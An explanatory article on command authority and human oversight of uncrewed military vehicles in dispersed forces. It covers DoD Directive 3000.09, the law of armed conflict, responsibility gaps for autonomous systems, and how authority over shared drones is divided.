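# Human-machine teaming and command authority in dispersed military forces

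## What a dispersed force with uncrewed vehicles has to decide

In military usage, human-machine teaming means people and partly self-directing machines carrying out a task together. Most of these machines are uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, steered by a person at a distance or by software on board. Command authority is the lawful power to decide what a military unit does and to give it orders. In a dispersed force, units work toward one purpose but are too far apart, or too poorly connected, for anyone to supervise them constantly. Armed forces are spreading out and buying uncrewed vehicles at the same time, so a few people end up directing many machines over links that often fail. Somebody therefore has to settle beforehand who decides what.

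### Why forces spread out

The naval analyst Filipoff (2024) notes in *Executing distributed operations in an increasingly contested maritime environment* that the US Navy used to concentrate its ships in formations. Ships in a tight formation can defend one another, but they are also easy to find together, and long-range sensors can now find them at distances that missiles can also reach.

The US Navy calls its approach Distributed Maritime Operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), its main features appear to include spacing units farther apart, so that an enemy has more trouble finding them, and spreading sensors and weapons across more of them, so that the fleet loses fewer when one ship sinks. If a fleet spreads its sensors evenly across forty ships instead of four, one sinking removes a fortieth of them rather than a quarter. Uncrewed vessels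 and aircraft matter to the plan because they let the Navy add platforms without finding a crew for each one.

On land, the pressure to disperse comes from small drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* reports that drones in Ukraine endanger anyone and anything within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front, and that both armies have had to scatter their forces inside that zone.

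Air forces worry about aircraft being attacked on the ground. Under Agile Combat Employment (ACE), the US Air Force moves aircraft and crews from a large base to several smaller ones with fewer facilities. Aircraft left Al Udeid, the large base in Qatar that US forces use, before an Iranian attack, and some of the experts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘What ACE Is All About’* count that as a success for the idea. It was, but avoiding one attack is easier than staying dispersed and still operating weeks later.

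Garrett Aziz, who helped build an Air Force laboratory for defending bases, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ACE's Defensive Blind Spot* (2026) that a force that disperses without protecting its sites swaps one large vulnerability for many small ones. Every extra site needs fuel, repairs, communications and its own protection, but adding sites does not add Army units to protect them. Aziz has worked on the remedy he recommends, but this constraint exists regardless of his involvement. He also reports that Iranian attacks severely damaged the air operations centre at Al Udeid after control of the region's aircraft had moved to a base in South Carolina.

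A headquarters and its communications links are both targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), Chinese strategists assume that paralysing an opponent's command or logistics can bring victory without destroying its forces, and Russian strategists plan for much the same under the name "disorganization". One question the Congressional Research Service put to Congress in 2025 was whether the Navy's concept allows enough for a damaged network.

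All this pushes decisions outwards. People at the edge know more about what is happening there than a distant headquarters does, and headquarters sometimes cannot send them an answer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Air Force expects distance and jamming to make central direction less efficient and wants its people ready to decide for themselves.

### Who steers the boat, and who answers for it

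Military writers run "command and control" together as one phrase, and for most purposes that does no harm. With uncrewed vehicles it does.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as lawful authority over subordinates, which comes with rank or appointment and brings responsibility for what they do. In the Army's account, only an individual can command, so the authority belongs to the person who heads a headquarters and not to the headquarters itself. Control is regulating forces so that they do what the commander intends, and its elements are direction, feedback, information and communication. Much of control consists of measuring, comparing and adjusting, which machines do well.

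Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed boat to patrol one edge of a shipping lane. She sets its route, its hours and the waters it must stay out of. Software controls the rudder and throttle, and can steer around a ferry without anyone's approval. One night it follows an out-of-date chart into a neighbouring state's waters. Although the software was steering, the commander answers for where the boat went, because she sent it and because, under Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. She cannot discipline the boat, though she might discipline the officer who failed to update the chart.

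Joey Gagnard, a columnist on defence technology, writes in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that autonomy lets a commander delegate control to a machine while keeping command. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to carry out a stated function without further human input. He then blurs that distinction between control and command again by writing of the "authorities" that commanders assign to autonomous systems. A machine has permission to do certain things within limits, but the authority stays with whoever gave the permission.

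Definitions of control vary. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, describe it as monitoring and influencing how a force acts on its orders. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* defines it as the commander's own direction to her forces, a kind of communication. Under that narrower definition, software could help carry out control but never exercise it. Under either definition, a person makes the decisions and answers for them, while a machine can do some of the monitoring and steering. The US Air Force has also separated command from control in one of its slogans, which used to be "centralized control, decentralized execution". According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, it is now "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution".

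### Mission command, and what it takes for granted

Armies had to command distant troops long before they had uncrewed vehicles. After Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena, Prussian reformers spent decades working out how to run an army too large for its general to see. Under their method, which Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke championed, a commander gave a subordinate a goal, the means and a time limit, and left the rest to him. In the US Army's version, called mission command, a commander states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose the method. When the plan no longer fits or the radio fails, subordinates go by the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired result.

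The U.S. Army's reason for working this way is that no one in a battle ever knows enough to make every important decision, or can keep up with the number of them. American regulations of 1905 already warned against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime.

Commanders still keep some decisions for themselves, and they tighten or loosen control over the rest according to the risk, the unit's training, the legal and ethical ambiguity of the task, and how closely units have to work together. For example, they need tight control when several units cross a river at once, but usually not during a pursuit.

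But the doctrine assumes that subordinates are people. It rests on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, and the Army wants subordinates to understand the intent of commanders two levels above them. Each crewed ship in a dispersed fleet has a captain who can do that, but uncrewed boats carry sensors and no captain. Software can keep to a route, a boundary and a list of permitted actions, but it is uncertain how it will respond to something the list doesn't cover. Newer software may handle such situations better than older software, but that is a matter for testing, and the doctrine gives commanders no grounds to assume it.

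McDowell and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, are more hopeful. They imagine planning software at every level of command that would help leaders who have lost contact with one another predict what the others will do, as Moltke's officers could after years of training together. They present this as a vision, illustrated with fictional soldiers, and do not report any trials.

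### In, on and out of the loop

Uncrewed vehicles differ in where they move and nearly as much in what they cost to lose. The Atlantic Council's think-tank report *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) separates expendable vehicles, which mostly make a single trip, from "attritable" ones, which come back but are cheap enough to risk. An attritable aircraft usually costs $2 million to $20 million. High-end machines such as the MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, rank above both. Price affects delegation because a commander will more readily let a cheap aircraft keep flying out of contact than an expensive one.

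Three stock phrases describe how involved a person is in a vehicle's actions. Suppose an uncrewed patrol aircraft detects a tanker that has stopped broadcasting its position.

- With a person *in the loop*, the aircraft reports the tanker and holds its course until someone approves a closer look.
- With a person *on the loop*, it turns towards the tanker and reports that it is doing so. A supervisor, the person who watches over the vehicle, can call it back.
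- With a person *out of the loop*, it turns, and nobody is in a position to call it back before it gets there.

The middle arrangement has a precedent in how human soldiers work with their commanders. The Army wants subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it.

These labels apply to individual decisions, though people often mistakenly apply them to whole vehicles. The same aircraft may keep its height with everyone out of the loop, choose its search pattern with a supervisor on the loop, and pass a ship's name to the coastguard only with a person in the loop. The labels also depend on what is possible at a given moment, regardless of the supervisor's role on paper. A supervisor who is on the loop when the link works is out of the loop when the link fails or when another vehicle needs their attention.

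### Is it a team?

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines teaming as a process in which feedback between human and machine changes the behaviour of both. It contrasts this with artillery, where the gunner can predict what the gun will do and the gun returns no findings of its own. An uncrewed aircraft that classifies what it sees does return findings, and its operator changes plans in response. A sonar set arguably passes this test too, so the boundary is less clear than the artillery example suggests. The paper also distinguishes teaming from full autonomy, in which a system makes decisions with no human involvement beyond design and launch.

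The Atlantic Council defines human-machine teaming more broadly, to include any AI that works alongside people, even software with no physical form. Under that definition, an analyst and a program that sorts photographs for them count as a team, so the term excludes little.

Some writers would drop the word "teaming" because a teammate, in ordinary speech, shares the aim and some of the blame, and a machine does neither. The Army's own vocabulary gives them some support. It defines mutual trust as confidence that commanders, subordinates and partners have in one another, and a machine has no such confidence. There is also a practical risk that people who think of a machine as a colleague may rely on it as they would on a colleague, and may begin to treat it as responsible when it cannot be. The definition by Kaushal and colleagues avoids most of these objections, since a feedback loop only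 describes how the work is done. The word is worth keeping in that sense, provided it does not imply that the machine has the standing of a colleague.

### A force in a strait

The US Navy has tried a similar arrangement. Its 5th Fleet set up Task Force 59 in September 2021 to experiment with uncrewed boats, uncrewed aircraft and AI, largely to watch more of the sea and reserve its crewed ships for the contacts that needed them.

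A hypothetical force watches merchant shipping in a strait from a headquarters on the mainland, two ships and a post on an island. It has 24 uncrewed vehicles, 16 aircraft and 8 boats, and its links work 70% of the time. Some events need a decision from the commander, such as a tanker going silent, two vehicles converging on one contact, or an aircraft running low on fuel while following a suspicious ship. There are 12 of these events an hour in calm periods and 60 an hour in a surge. Each decision takes the commander 90 seconds.

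| | Calm | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Events that need a decision, per hour | 12 | 60 |
| Time the commander needs for them | 18 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Events that come up while the link is down, on average | 3.6 | 18 |

In calm periods the commander is busy for less than a third of the hour. In a surge she faces 60 decisions an hour, which would take her 90 minutes. She can make at most 40, so 20 are left over after the first hour and 40 after the second, when a new event has to wait an hour for a decision. Overload and lost links are separate problems. Better radios would not reduce the backlog, and more staff would not help with the three or four events an hour that occur out of contact even on a quiet day.

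The last row of the table also overstates how well the force would perform, because it assumes that links fail at random. An opponent trying to disrupt command would jam them during the surge.

Whoever sets up this force has to settle nine things, roughly in this order, because the early answers limit the later ones:

1. Which decisions must stay with people, and who answers for them? The US directive on autonomous weapons takes up the question for weapons, but a force that only watches ships faces it too.
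2. Which commander holds authority over vehicles that the two ships and the island post share? Some armed forces have created new drone commands, which adds a candidate.
3. Within a single task, such as identifying a ship, which parts go to people and which to machines?
4. How many of the 24 vehicles can one person supervise at once?
5. What should orders tell people and vehicles to do during the 30% of the time when the links are down?
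6. How do vehicles from different sites keep out of each other's way and cover the whole strait?
7. How far should people rely on what the machines report, and how do they notice when that reliance no longer fits the machines' performance?
8. How does a supervisor spot trouble and step in quickly enough, with 60 events an hour coming in?
9. How does the force test all this before it depends on it, and what does it change after an accident?

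## Which decisions must stay with people, and who answers for them

Pentagon policy in 2021 did not require a person to authorise an engagement at any point, but some in the US military thought it did, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. One of them was Marc Pelini, a US colonel who set requirements for drone defences and who described the policy that way in February 2021. People setting up a force with uncrewed vehicles who make the same mistake may never reserve the important decisions for humans, because they believe a general rule already does.

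### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pelini was talking about Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 original. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version did not radically change the policy and called the revision an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. The directive classifies weapons by whether a person picks the target.

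A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A group must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla, and cannot be a whole class of vessel. The weapon's software may still find, track and rank candidates and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets with no further input. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which have a person "on the loop" who can break off an engagement but does not have to approve it.

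| Type of weapon | What the operator still decides | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Which target or specific group to engage | Not needed |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Whether to activate it, and whether to stop it | Needed, except for certain defences of bases, crewed platforms and uncrewed vehicles, and then only against objects |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Whether to activate it | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming (an exception that covers supervised weapons too) |

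Designers must build all of them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. A commander might exercise all her judgment hours before the weapon fires, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The weapon must then finish the engagement within the area and period she intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator.

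The directive contains no general "human in the loop" rule. The phrase does not appear in its policy or definitions, and such a rule would make much of the text pointless, because pages of it cover how officials approve weapons that select their own targets.

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Among other things, they check that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, that operators can understand its displays and switch functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review when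 the military need is urgent. Outsiders cannot tell how often reviews or waivers happen, and the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023) asked.

The directive doesn't establish whether the US military currently authorises any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security reads it as meaning that none is authorised, and that may well be the practice, but the three officials could approve one and the directive doesn't oblige them to announce it. Inspecting a weapon's hardware wouldn't show whether it is used autonomously either. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators have made the final decision on each target, so in practice it has been a semi-autonomous weapon. A change of procedure could quickly make it a fully autonomous one. The directive therefore forbids commanders in the field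 to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval without first getting it.

None of this applies to the force in the strait, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous. A US force of this kind would instead rely on the department's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for how they use it, and on a 2021 memo about responsible AI. The memo is weaker than an instruction, as Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, pointed out. Her team surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some at an early stage. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

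### A deadline that passed

The directive is due for replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) is dated 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon was still revising the text later that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A replacement would appear in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, which is the place to check before relying on the 2023 text.

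The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It aims to promote the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and it defines that chain as a succession of individuals, which leaves no place in it for software. Another passage makes commanders accountable for privacy and civil liberties but does not mention the use of force.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its account. A person initiates each action in current practice, but the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that US forces may one day need completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.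 That assurance is consistent with the doctrine's possible future because it describes the present, but it is not a rule. The doctrine is firmer on responsibility, making commanders answerable for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for keeping to the law, whatever automated tools they use.

Some members of Congress want a formal rule that humans keep authority over lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to that effect to the annual defence bill. A Senate panel has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but panel approval is only an early step toward law.

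CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Of the proposals, this one would matter most to a surveillance force, because the directive might then extend to unarmed aircraft whose pictures feed the chain.

### Positions abroad, and the talks in Geneva

US allies have chosen wording that is about as flexible, some of which is collected on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. British defence policy of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the ministry's wider framework calls for "meaningful human control" through whatever human involvement suits the context. NATO's principles combine appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility. Neither the British nor the NATO wording names a decision that a machine may never make. The British position may also be changing.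 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets, but the account is third-hand and gives no details.

China has called for a ban that would cover very few weapons. In papers submitted to UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described the weapons it would prohibit as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A weapon with a working off switch would seem to fall outside that description, and probably no armed force would want a weapon it could not switch off.

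According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict the rest.

The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are the obvious place to agree on such a treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block all the others. In September 2026 the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed from the draft text, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. One safeguard, the closest the draft came to an international "human in the loop" rule, would have required a person to verify any AI-selected target before a strike.

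In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. At the review conference in November, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach favoured by around 100 states, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties settled for two more years of work on an instrument, which may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It changes nothing for somebody setting up a force now, since there is no dedicated treaty and one is unlikely before 2028.

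### What the law of armed conflict already requires

General law still applies, and it places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most rules on attacks, is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and give up an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law, and Directive 3000.09 holds everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to the law of war.

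Lawyers disagree about how much of this work a machine can do. Some think that a person must assess every attack, because weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes human judgment. Others think that planners can do the weighing beforehand for a limited area and period, and can use software to help verify targets. Article 57 leaves room for the second view because it does not prescribe how planners must verify targets. But planners can only weigh what they can foresee. The longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less their assessment covers, and if they order an attack on a formation that then scatters, their assessment may no longer apply at all. The duty to cancel an attack is even harder to meet at a distance, because a force whose links work 70% of the time cannot count on being able to recall a weapon.

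### What the force in the strait keeps for people

The force in the strait attacks nobody, so the rules on attacks do not apply to it directly. But if one of its aircraft identifies a tanker and a warship later fires on that tanker, the identification was part of the verification that Article 57 requires.

A sensible rule for this force is that people make any decision that affects those outside it and is hard to undo. Such decisions include passing a ship's identity to a unit that may use force, asking the coastguard to board a ship, and sending a boat into a neighbour's waters. People should also decide on any change to the vehicles' limits or software, because it affects every later decision the machines make. The machine can usually decide whether to turn an aircraft for a closer look, since the worst likely result is wasted fuel.

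Decisions reserved for people may go unmade when links fail. If the commander reserves every event in a calm hour, the three or four that occur while the link is down will go unanswered. If she reserves a quarter of the events, only about one an hour will. She should therefore reserve a decision only where waiting, or missing the chance entirely, is better than a machine's mistake. A decision is also no longer reserved in practice once approval has become a formality.

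### What a commander should have known

When a soldier commits a war crime, his superiors may also be legally responsible. Article 87 of the Protocol obliges commanders to prevent breaches by people under their command and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who failed to take all feasible measures within his power, if he knew of the breach or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

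Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if the crimes result from her failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if she knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

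The two tests differ on whether a commander must seek out information about his forces. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, applying a test much like the Protocol's, held in 2001 that a commander is liable only if information available to him put him on notice. Judges at the International Criminal Court held in 2009, in the case of Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, that "should have known" also implies an active duty to find out.

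Commanders of dispersed forces have difficulty finding out what their troops are doing, and courts have disagreed about how much allowance to make for that. In 1945 a US military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although American attacks had wrecked much of his communications. In 2018 appeal judges acquitted Bemba, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in another country. Neither man had designed the arrangement that kept information from him. Courts would probably make less allowance for a commander who set up her own reporting system and left a gap in it.

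These rules depend on a subordinate committing a breach, so they fit machines badly. Software has no intent, and no court can try it. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and no person meant it to, there may be no underlying crime for a superior to answer for. The superior can still be guilty through her own acts, for instance if she launched the weapon knowing that it would hit civilians. An armed force can also discipline or dismiss a negligent commander without proving that anybody committed a crime. The test of knowledge is useful there, applied to the machine's record instead of a subordinate's. That record covers how the machine performed in trials, which conditions it cannot handle, and what has already gone wrong with it. It exists only if somebody keeps monitoring the system after it enters service, and three of the ten officials in the watchdog's survey could not confirm that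 anybody does.

### Can responsibility go missing?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can control it and foresee what it will do. A machine that learns in use may follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could have predicted. Neither of them then deserves the blame for what it does, and the machine itself can't be held responsible.

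Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it unfair to blame programmers for choices a system makes by itself, especially if they had warned of the risk, or to blame a commander for what she could not control. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for its deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

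The usual reply is that whoever decides to deploy the machine is responsible. A commander who sends out a machine she knows is unpredictable has risked other people's lives, and the unpredictability counts against her. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), extends responsibility up the hierarchy to the officers and civilian leaders who set the conditions in which a weapon operates.

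This reply seems right for most cases. A driver who sets out with bad brakes is responsible for the crash even if he could not have said where it would happen. But the reply holds only if the person who deploys the machine knows about the risk, or could know, and is free to refuse. A lieutenant ordered to use a system that the Pentagon has approved may have no way to know about the risk and no freedom to refuse.

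The remaining gap is harm that happens even though everyone has taken reasonable care. Nobody deserves blame for that, just as nobody does for many accidents that involve no software. Somebody still has to explain what happened and put it right. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, the state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and it may owe compensation for breaches even if no court convicts anyone.

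Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents, including the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the people nearest to an automated system were blamed although they had limited control over it. They absorbed the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact, and the system's reputation survived. A military organisation needs to name someone in its accident report, so it probably blames the wrong person more often than it blames nobody.

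Some theorists think it is a mistake to look for a single agent. In *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber treat agency as a product of people and machines in combination, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous the machine is by itself. This is a convincing description of a patrol boat, its software and its supervisor, and an accident investigator who ignored it would miss most of the causes. But it does not follow that the machine shares the responsibility. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that machines can act in a limited sense, but only as the junior party in a collaboration that people supervise and can stop, which makes those people responsible. The US Army's rule that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility leads to the same result.

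### One fault, three commanders

Suppose the captains of the two ships in the strait have three uncrewed boats each, and the officer on the island has two. All eight run the same steering software. After an update, the software no longer recognises unlit wooden fishing boats at night, and each uncrewed boat has a near miss about once every 16 nights. On the tenth night, one of the island's boats hits a fishing boat, and a fisherman drowns.

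Suppose also that a careful officer would suspect the software after three similar near misses. On average, a captain with three boats would wait 16 nights for three near misses, and the island officer would wait 24. Someone who received reports from all eight boats would wait 6. So by the tenth night the three local commanders probably had no good reason to suspect the update, while the commander at headquarters did, if the reports had reached her.

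If reports of the near misses hadn't reached her, the two tests of knowledge give different answers. Both apply only by analogy, since the drowning is an accident and not a war crime. She would not be responsible under the Protocol's test, because she had no information to act on, but she could be held responsible under the Rome Statute's, because she should have made sure that near misses from all three sites were reported to her.

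There is little responsibility gap in this case. A night trial among wooden boats would have exposed the fault, so somebody could have foreseen it. Matthias's argument would be stronger if the software had developed the fault by learning at sea, in a way no trial could have revealed. Even then, a person would have decided to let it keep learning in service.

If the deployment reply applies to whoever sent the boats out, all three local commanders are responsible. They made the same decision on the same information, and the collision happened on the island officer's watch only by chance, so he deserves no more blame than the two captains. But none of them chose the software update that put the fault into all eight boats. Whoever signed for it without a night trial has the most to answer for. In a US force there should be such a person, because the June memorandum requires that no company be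 able to make material changes to an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

If Elish is right, though, the inquiry will start with the supervisor on the island, whose screen showed open water. That supervisor's best protection is a record that the force writes before the boats sail. It should name who accepted the software and on the basis of which trials, who receives near-miss reports from every site, and who can order all eight boats back to harbour. The last name is the hardest to fill in, because none of the three local commanders can give orders to the other two.

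## Which commander holds authority over shared vehicles

Only someone with authority over both captains and the island officer, most likely the commander at headquarters, can order all eight boats in the strait back to harbour. But authority over a vehicle has several parts, and different people often hold them. An officer may direct an aircraft that one unit owns and another repairs. If their orders don't specify who holds which part, they will have to settle that while disagreeing about where the aircraft should go.

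### Four kinds of authority

US joint doctrine, the shared rulebook of the armed services, names each part of command authority. The definitions below come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for the Armed Forces of the United States* (2013, amended 2017), and anyone drafting real orders should check for a later edition. Suppose the island post lends an aircraft to one of the ships for a night.

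| Authority | What its holder can do with the aircraft | What its holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Give it missions, move it to another unit, lend tactical control of it to someone else | Run its maintenance and supply, or discipline its crew, unless a superior adds those powers |
| Tactical control | Direct its movements for the task in hand | Reorganise the unit it came from |
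| Support (for the commander who receives it) | Set the priorities, timing and duration of the help | Choose which aircraft comes or how its crew flies it |
| Administrative control | Repair and supply it, train and discipline its crew | Choose its missions |

In the strait, the headquarters commander would normally hold operational control of all 24 vehicles. The captain would hold tactical control of the borrowed aircraft until morning, and the island would keep administrative control, so it would still repair the engine. Different commanders can hold these different powers over the same vehicle, but two commanders may not exercise the same power over the same force at the same time, a rule known as unity of command. When a vehicle changes hands, the order must therefore state which powers the new commander gains and which the old one gives up.

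Support is the loosest of the four, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as "somewhat vague but very flexible" by design. If a captain asks the unit on the island for help and it has no aircraft to spare, neither can settle the matter, and one of them has to take it to the commander above both, who may be out of reach. An order that sets up a support relationship should therefore state the priorities in advance, along with what the supporting unit may change in an emergency.

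Coordinating authority is a weaker power, whose holder can require other commanders to consult but cannot make them agree. A dispersed force may find it attractive because nobody has to give anything up. It works for planning next week's patrols, but it is little use when two captains want the same aircraft and the aircraft has an hour of fuel left.

Uncrewed aircraft make it harder to settle which commander has authority. Many of the larger ones stay up much longer than comparable crewed aircraft, so several units may use one in a single flight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019) describes split operations, in which one crew launches and lands the aircraft at its base while another flies the mission from somewhere else. Uncrewed aircraft also have no pilot on board, as crewed aircraft do, to notice when two headquarters give different orders.

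### Local owners, a pool, or a central force

Suppose headquarters, the two ships and the island each own four of the 16 aircraft. A site needs two aircraft when it is quiet and eight when it is busy.

Local ownership lets commanders act quickly. A captain who sees a tanker go silent can send her own aircraft without asking anyone, even when she is cut off from headquarters, and she already knows her crews. US practice largely leaves the smallest uncrewed aircraft, those up to 55 pounds, to their owners. These aircraft normally appear in the daily order that schedules a region's flights only if they might interfere with other aircraft.

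When one site is busy and the other three are quiet, the busy site has four aircraft and needs eight, while six sit idle at the other sites. The commanders who own the idle aircraft have little reason to offer them, since their own sites may get busy next.

A pool solves that problem. The four sites need 14 aircraft in that same hour, and the pool has 16. If two sites are busy at once, the four need 20, and somebody has to decide which sites get fewer than they need. Pools suit vehicles that are scarce and can reach the whole area, which is why US regional commanders usually share out their long-range surveillance aircraft this way. Units are supposed to ask for the information they need and let the people running the pool choose the aircraft.

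But pools are too slow for a captain whose tanker has just stopped responding. The standard US cycle takes about 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the first flight, and each service normally reports what it can lend at least 36 hours before the flying period begins. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore let the air component commander, who runs the pool, redirect an aircraft in flight, and she can delegate that power to a mission commander on the ground or in the air. She can redirect only aircraft that a service has lent to the pool. If a service has listed an aircraft on the schedule just so that others can avoid it, she needs permission from that service's own commander or from the joint commander above them both.

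Even this faster route depends on two communication links. In the strait, a captain's request has to reach headquarters, and headquarters then has to reach whoever is using the aircraft. If each link works 70% of the time and they fail independently, both work only 49% of the time, so about half of urgent requests would fail at the first attempt.

A central drone organisation goes further than a pool by recruiting and training the crews, buying the vehicles and often deciding how to use them. The US military already runs long-haul transport aircraft in roughly this way. Transportation Command normally keeps operational control of them and supports the regional commands, because a cargo aircraft may serve three regions in a week.

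The main argument for putting drones under a central organisation is that a specialised one learns faster. In 2024 Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its armed forces, which develops drones, uses them at the front and carries out long-range strikes. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, said in September 2026 that new technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the army has finished buying it (quoted by the retired Australian general Ryan, 2026). An organisation that works only on drones can follow such changes and pass one unit's discovery to the rest.

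Ukraine's brigades kept their own drone units, which answer to the brigade commander. A brigade knows the ground and can redirect its crews in minutes, while the central drone force can bring in scarcer equipment and more experienced crews. When both fly over the same stretch of front, they may send drones to the same place, or each may assume the other has sent one, so someone above both has to divide the work.

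Russia has formed a similar branch. Its defence ministry had already created a drone centre called Rubicon in 2024, which sent detachments to the parts of the front that mattered most to the high command. A local commander who receives a detachment gains good crews but may lose them when the high command's priorities change.

Both countries in this war use central and local forces against each other, so it is hard to tell which arrangement works better. The Ukrainian combination suggests a sensible division in which units keep the cheap short-range vehicles they use every day, while scarce long-range ones go into a pool. A central organisation would handle training and buying, though such organisations tend to want control of the vehicles as well.

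### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is planning a central organisation of its own. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command is a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services in a region or for a function such as transport. The Senate's armed services committee had already proposed a similar command under a four-star general in June, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

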